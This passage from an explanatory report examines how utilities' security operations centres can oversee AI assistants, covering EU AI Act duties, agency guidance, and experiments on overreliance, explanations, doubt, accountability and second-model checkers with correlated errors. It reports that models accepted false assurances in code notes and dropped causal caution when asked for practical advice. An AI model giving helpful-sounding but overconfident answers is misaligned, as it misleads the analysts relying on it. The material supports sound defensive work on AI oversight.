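The Commission also exempts a tool that warns a control room of impending outages, so the rules meant to make the operator's oversight effective do not apply to it. Its reasons include that a wrong warning does not itself cause an outage and that the operator decides what to do. This reasoning depends on the operator recognising a wrong warning. An operator who trusts a wrong warning may switch loads needlessly, and one who depends on the tool may miss an outage it failed to predict.

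At the water company, an assistant that explains a scrambled command is almost certainly exempt. If the company also gave it pressure readings and asked whether to isolate the pumps, the company would find it harder to argue that the assistant served only cybersecurity. The vendor's stated purpose matters because, under the Omnibus, a safety function depends on what the provider intended. But under Article 25, a company that changes a system's purpose in a way that makes it high-risk takes on the provider's duties. A utility should therefore get legal advice before it turns a general assistant into an adviser on plant safety.

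The Act also excludes systems used only for military, defence or national security purposes, so it would not cover an intelligence agency's attribution tool.

One binding duty does apply to an ordinary SOC assistant, because Article 4 covers providers and deployers of any AI system. It originally required them to ensure, as far as they could, that their staff had a sufficient level of "AI literacy". As amended by the Omnibus, it requires only measures that support the development of that literacy, and states that they need not guarantee any particular level.

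### What the official advice adds

The agencies' guidance on AI in operational technology (OT) is more specific than the law but is not binding. CISA, Australia's ASD and partners in five other countries released it on 3 December 2025, according to NSA (2025). CISA and ASD's ACSC write that large language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in OT. They warn that operators who rely too heavily on AI can overlook safety information that the AI misses, and can lose the skills to run equipment by hand.

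The agencies' most useful advice is to train operators to check the AI's output against other sensors, such as voltage readings, and against what they can see, hear or feel. An attacker who alters the logs would then also have to alter the physical gauges. Operators should also know how many false alarms to expect relative to real events, and should set performance limits below which the plant stops using the AI. The agencies warn that when AI directly controls equipment, a problem can escalate before anyone notices, so having a person in charge may not be enough.

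The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) is still working on its advice. *Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence (Cyber AI Profile)* (Megas, Cuthill and colleagues, 2025), a preliminary draft, applies NIST's voluntary Cybersecurity Framework to AI, including its use in cyber defence. Public comments closed on 30 January 2026, and NIST held working sessions in April and May. The project's web page, *Cyber SI Profile*, lists the comments as still under review and now uses "Super Intelligence" instead of "Artificial Intelligence" in the name. AlgeriaTech reports that NIST also released a concept note in April 2026 for a separate profile on trustworthy AI in critical infrastructure.

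| Rule or guidance | Status | What it asks | Covers an ordinary SOC assistant? |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 14 | Binding for critical infrastructure from 2 December 2027 | Design that allows effective oversight and awareness of automation bias | Usually not |
| AI Act, Article 4 | Binding now | Measures to support AI literacy | Yes |
| CISA and ASD's guidance | Advice | Human involvement in critical decisions, and checks against other sensors | Where the AI is part of OT or uses its data |
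| NIST's cyber profile | Voluntary, still a draft | To be settled | Yes, as part of AI-enabled defence |

A requirement for human oversight can also give false comfort. Green (2022), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, surveyed 41 policies and concluded that people are unable to provide the oversight the policies expect. He argued that such policies can make a faulty system look acceptable. Johannes Walter, an economist quoted in IAPP's *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs*, said that too many people see oversight as "a panacea". Neither argument is a reason to remove human reviewers. Experiments show that how well reviewers perform depends on when they see the model's answer, how easily they can check it and what their managers hold them responsible for.

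### Deciding before seeing the answer

The simplest change is to make the reviewer commit to a verdict before seeing the model's. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) tested this with 199 online participants. Participants saw pictures of meals and chose how to replace a high-carbohydrate ingredient with a similar-tasting one that had fewer carbohydrates. A simulated AI gave recommendations, some of them wrong.

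The researchers tested three "cognitive forcing functions", designs that make people think before they accept an answer. Some participants gave their own answer before they saw the AI's, some had to wait for the AI's answer, and some saw it only if they clicked a button. Other participants saw the AI's answer immediately, with an explanation or a statement of its uncertainty. The forcing designs reduced overreliance compared with these simpler designs.

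Participants gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced overreliance most. A company that chose its security assistant by user satisfaction might therefore reject the safest version. The designs helped people who enjoy demanding thought more than others. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* cites the same experiment as evidence that people who enjoy such thinking less are more likely to overrely, so the designs may be least effective for the people most prone to overreliance.

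Deciding first also takes time. If it adds three minutes to each of 48 alerts, it takes up 144 minutes, or 30 per cent of an eight-hour shift. Doing it only for two alerts about pump controls would take six minutes. The extra time is a good reason to reserve this step for alerts where a mistake could do serious harm.

Deciding first could also make an analyst stick to a wrong initial answer. In the earlier example, the model was right 90 per cent of the time, and the reviewer accepted 60 per cent of its wrong answers and overrode 5 per cent of its right ones, for an error rate of 10.5 per cent. Suppose deciding first reduces the share of wrong answers she accepts to 45 per cent but raises the share of right answers she overrides to 7 per cent. The error rate then rises slightly, to 10.8 per cent, even though she accepts fewer of the model's wrong answers.

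*Trusting the Tool* tested a similar approach with a language model as the user of advice. In one version of its code-review experiment, the model judged each function before seeing the analyser's notes, then reconsidered. This raised its detection of flaws by only 5 points when the notes contained false assurances, which could have been chance. It also raised the model's overall accuracy by about 5 points when the notes were true. People may respond differently, and no published experiment appears to have tested deciding first with working SOC analysts and a language model.

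### Explanations that people can check

Explanations can reduce or increase overreliance, depending largely on how hard they are to check. In the 2021 experiment by Bansal and colleagues mentioned earlier, people judged whether reviews of beers and books were positive or answered questions from a law-school admission test, with help from AI systems about as accurate as they were. People working with AI did better than people or AI alone, but explanations did not improve results further because they made the AI's answers more persuasive whether those answers were right or wrong.

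*Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2023) reports five studies in which 731 participants worked with a simulated AI to find the exit from a maze. Explanations reduced overreliance when the maze was hard to solve but the explanation made the AI's answer easy to check. They made little difference when people could easily solve the maze themselves. Paying people more for correct answers also affected how much they overrelied. The results suggest that people weigh the effort of checking against what they gain from it.

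In an experiment, Sunnie Kim and colleagues gave 308 people factual questions and a language model's responses (*Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, 2025). Adding an explanation increased reliance on right and wrong answers alike. People relied less on wrong answers when the response included sources, or when its explanation contradicted itself.

*Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness* (Si, Goyal and colleagues, 2024) compared 80 people's fact-checking with model explanations and with search results. People worked faster with the explanations and were about as accurate overall, but they relied too much on explanations that were wrong. Showing arguments for and against each claim reduced this overreliance, although people still did no better than with search results alone. A security operations center that measured only speed and average accuracy in a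 similar test would prefer the explanations and overlook the mistakes they caused.

For the scrambled command at the water company, the assistant should therefore show the decoded text beside its explanation, so that the analyst can compare them in seconds. Claims about who wrote the command are harder to check. The assistant could link each claim to a specific log entry or report, but an analyst who opens every link may still find only the same guess in an earlier report.

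Providing a source also doesn't ensure that it will be used. *Trusting the Tool* tested printing the cited line of code beside each of the analyser's notes. The models still accepted false assurances as often as before, even when the line contradicted the note. The human experiments don't guarantee that a tired analyst would read the line more carefully than the models did.

### Doubts in the answer

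A model's answers can also include expressions of doubt. In *"I'm Not Sure, But..."*, a 2024 experiment by Sunnie Kim and colleagues, 404 participants answered medical questions, some with help from a fictional AI search engine. When the system's answers expressed doubt in the first person, as in the title, participants agreed with them less and answered more accurately, though they still followed some wrong answers. Impersonal phrases such as "It's not clear, but" had a weaker effect that was not statistically significant.

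Phrases that express doubt help most when the model attaches them to the answers most likely to be wrong. Suppose a model makes ten mistakes in 100 assessments and marks 20 assessments as uncertain. If eight of those 20 are mistakes, an analyst who checks only the uncertain assessments will review eight of the ten mistakes. If the model marks 20 at random, checking them will cover only about two. GPT-4o's poor calibration in the threat-report tests is a reason to measure how well a model's expressions of doubt match its mistakes before relying on them.

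The type of request also affects whether a model's answer includes caveats. *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* tested four models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google on six business scenarios, each with a correlation that did not establish a cause. The models expressed suitable caution in 92 to 100 per cent of trials when asked to examine the evidence academically, but in 7 to 18 per cent when asked for practical advice on the same evidence. A follow-up prompt asking them to reconsider the causal relationships restored caution in 71 to 100 per cent of cases.

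Caution was always the right answer in these scenarios, so the study can't show whether the follow-up would also make a model less confident in a well-supported conclusion. It also did not concern cyber attacks. Still, the result suggests asking two separate questions in a SOC. An analyst who begins with "What should I tell the director?" may get a confident recommendation, while "What does this log fail to establish?" asks the model to describe the gaps. The analyst also has to keep those gaps in the report, which the university analysts did not always do.

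### Who answers for the decision?

Holding people accountable helps if they are accountable for the right thing. In *Accountability and Automation Bias*, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (2000) gave students a simulated flight task with an imperfect automated aid. Students who were told they would have to account for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions made fewer errors of omission and commission than students who were not held accountable. Accountability for response time or steering did not have the same benefit.

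Many SOCs track how quickly analysts close tickets. If managers ask only about speed, adding an analyst's name to the ticket is unlikely to make her check more. A manager could instead choose some closed alerts each week and ask the analyst to show which evidence supported each verdict. She should have access to that evidence and the authority to delay a decision, or she will take the blame for mistakes she could not have caught. The experiment did not test whether accountability keeps working over months of ordinary shifts.

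The evidence for requiring a second signature is weaker than the practice's popularity suggests. In the training experiment described above, Skitka, Mosier and colleagues also found that pairs were just as likely as individuals to miss events that the aid failed to flag and to follow its wrong instructions. A second reviewer who looks at the same screen as the first may trust it too.

Suppose each reviewer, working alone, would accept 60 per cent of a model's wrong answers. If two reviewers judge separately and their mistakes are independent, both accept only 36 per cent. If the second reviewer sees the first one's approval and accepts 90 per cent of the wrong answers the first accepted, 54 per cent get through. The Act's requirement that biometric matches be verified separately is therefore sensible, but reviewers who see the same AI output may still make the same mistake.

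### Using a second model as a checker

A second language model doesn't get tired, but it has the same problem. If each model is wrong 10 per cent of the time and their errors are independent, both are wrong in 0.10 × 0.10, or 1 per cent, of cases. But if the second model is wrong in 60 per cent of the cases where the first is wrong, both are wrong in 0.10 × 0.60, or 6 per cent, of cases. The table assumes that each verdict is either "attack" or "harmless".

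| Second model fails when the first does | Both wrong | Models disagree | Share of agreed verdicts that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% of the time (independent) | 1% | 18% | 1.2% |
| 30% | 3% | 14% | 3.5% |
| 60% | 6% | 8% | 6.5% |
| 100% | 10% | 0% | 10% |

A second model that checks the first will disagree with it less often if the two share more of the same mistakes. Analysts then have fewer disputes to resolve, so the second model may seem to work better in daily use even though more wrong verdicts get through. If a vendor claims that two models agree on 92 per cent of alerts, a buyer can't tell how much of that agreement comes from shared mistakes unless the vendor also reports how often both are wrong.

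Models do share mistakes. Elliot Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, examined more than 350 models. On one set of test questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time. In the example, by contrast, 60 per cent is how often the second model fails at all when the first one does. They also found that larger, more accurate models had highly correlated errors even when they came from different companies, so buying the checker from a different vendor may help less as models improve.

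A company can estimate the overlap by testing the model and the checker on the same alerts with known answers. On 200 alerts, a model with a 10 per cent error rate makes about 20 mistakes. An independent checker with the same error rate would also get about two of those 20 wrong, while the checker in the 6 per cent example would get about 12 wrong. The test needs alerts like the ones that matter, including attacks, because a model's mistakes on backup jobs may be a poor guide to its mistakes on pump controls.

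How the company uses the checker may matter more than which checker it buys. When GPT-4.1 reviewed its own decisions on alerts, it overturned far more right decisions than wrong ones. The separate checking step in *Trusting the Tool* did better, although it apparently used the same model as the main review. The improvement therefore seems to have come from giving the model a narrower question and the original evidence.

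The review model also did better when the researchers gave it the check's findings. On the development data, when the notes contained false assurances, removing the refuted claims raised detection of flaws by 6 points, while listing them as contradicted by the code raised it by 13. In the final test on new functions, the number of answers that disputed a false assurance rose from 56 to 114 out of 141. The extra check doubled the number of model calls, although each checking call was short. For the second model, detection fell by 5 points when the notes were true, which may have been due to chance.

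When asked to verify true claims, the checker wrongly refuted 45 per cent of the concerns about missing safeguards but only 2 per cent of the assurances. A security operations centre that used such a checker to dismiss alarms could discard real ones. It would be safer to let the checker reopen an alarm that the first model called harmless, but to require a person or stronger evidence before it closes one.

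### A review procedure for one alert

Suppose that at 2:40 a.m. an unfamiliar account writes new settings to a pump controller, and the assistant calls the change scheduled maintenance. The company might review the alert like this:

| Step | What people do | Support |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Limit the danger | If the new settings could cause harm within minutes, the operator restores the old ones or runs the pump by hand | The cost calculation for responding to alarms, with no experiment |
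| 2. Judge independently | The analyst reads the raw records and writes down a verdict and a probability before she opens the assistant's answer | Experiments with online participants, not analysts |
| 3. Open the sources | She reads the record behind each important claim and lists searches the assistant did not run | Experiments support providing sources, but none supports the list of missing searches |
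| 4. Test the reassuring claims | She or a separate model checks each claim that the change was harmless against the original logs | An experiment on computer code, with a clear gain for only one of two models |
| 5. Ask the plant | She phones the engineer on duty, who compares the settings with the work order and reads a gauge | Past false alarms and official advice, with no experiment |
| 6. Get another verdict | Before a shutdown, another person judges the records without seeing the earlier verdicts | Untested in this form; pairs working together did no better than individuals |
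| 7. Sign and record | A named person answers for accuracy, and the report keeps any remaining doubts | Experiments on accountability with students and on stated doubts with members of the public |

The company should decide in advance which alerts get this review, based on what a mistake could do to the plant. The choice should not depend on how confident the assistant is, because its confident mistakes would then go unreviewed.

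In this case, the analyst might write "attack, 40 per cent" at step 2. The assistant's answer cites a real work order, and she might have closed the alert if she had read the answer first. At step 3 she finds the order is for a different pump. The engineer tells her nobody is working on this one and the pressure is rising. The operator switches to manual control.

Steps 2 to 5 might take 25 minutes, which is reasonable for an alert about pump controls but impossible for all 48 alerts in a shift. Nobody has tested the whole sequence, and the benefits of the individual steps might not add together. In *Trusting the Tool*, combining an early verdict with the separate check improved the model's performance against false assurances less than the check alone did.

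Managers can also compare the analyst's first verdict, from step 2, with her final verdict and what investigators later found, to count how often the assistant corrected her and how often it misled her. One utility will have too few real incidents to measure this quickly, so it would also need tests with planted errors. If the analyst has only ten minutes, steps 2 and 5 are probably the ones to keep, because they give her a judgment formed without the assistant and a fact the assistant had no access to.
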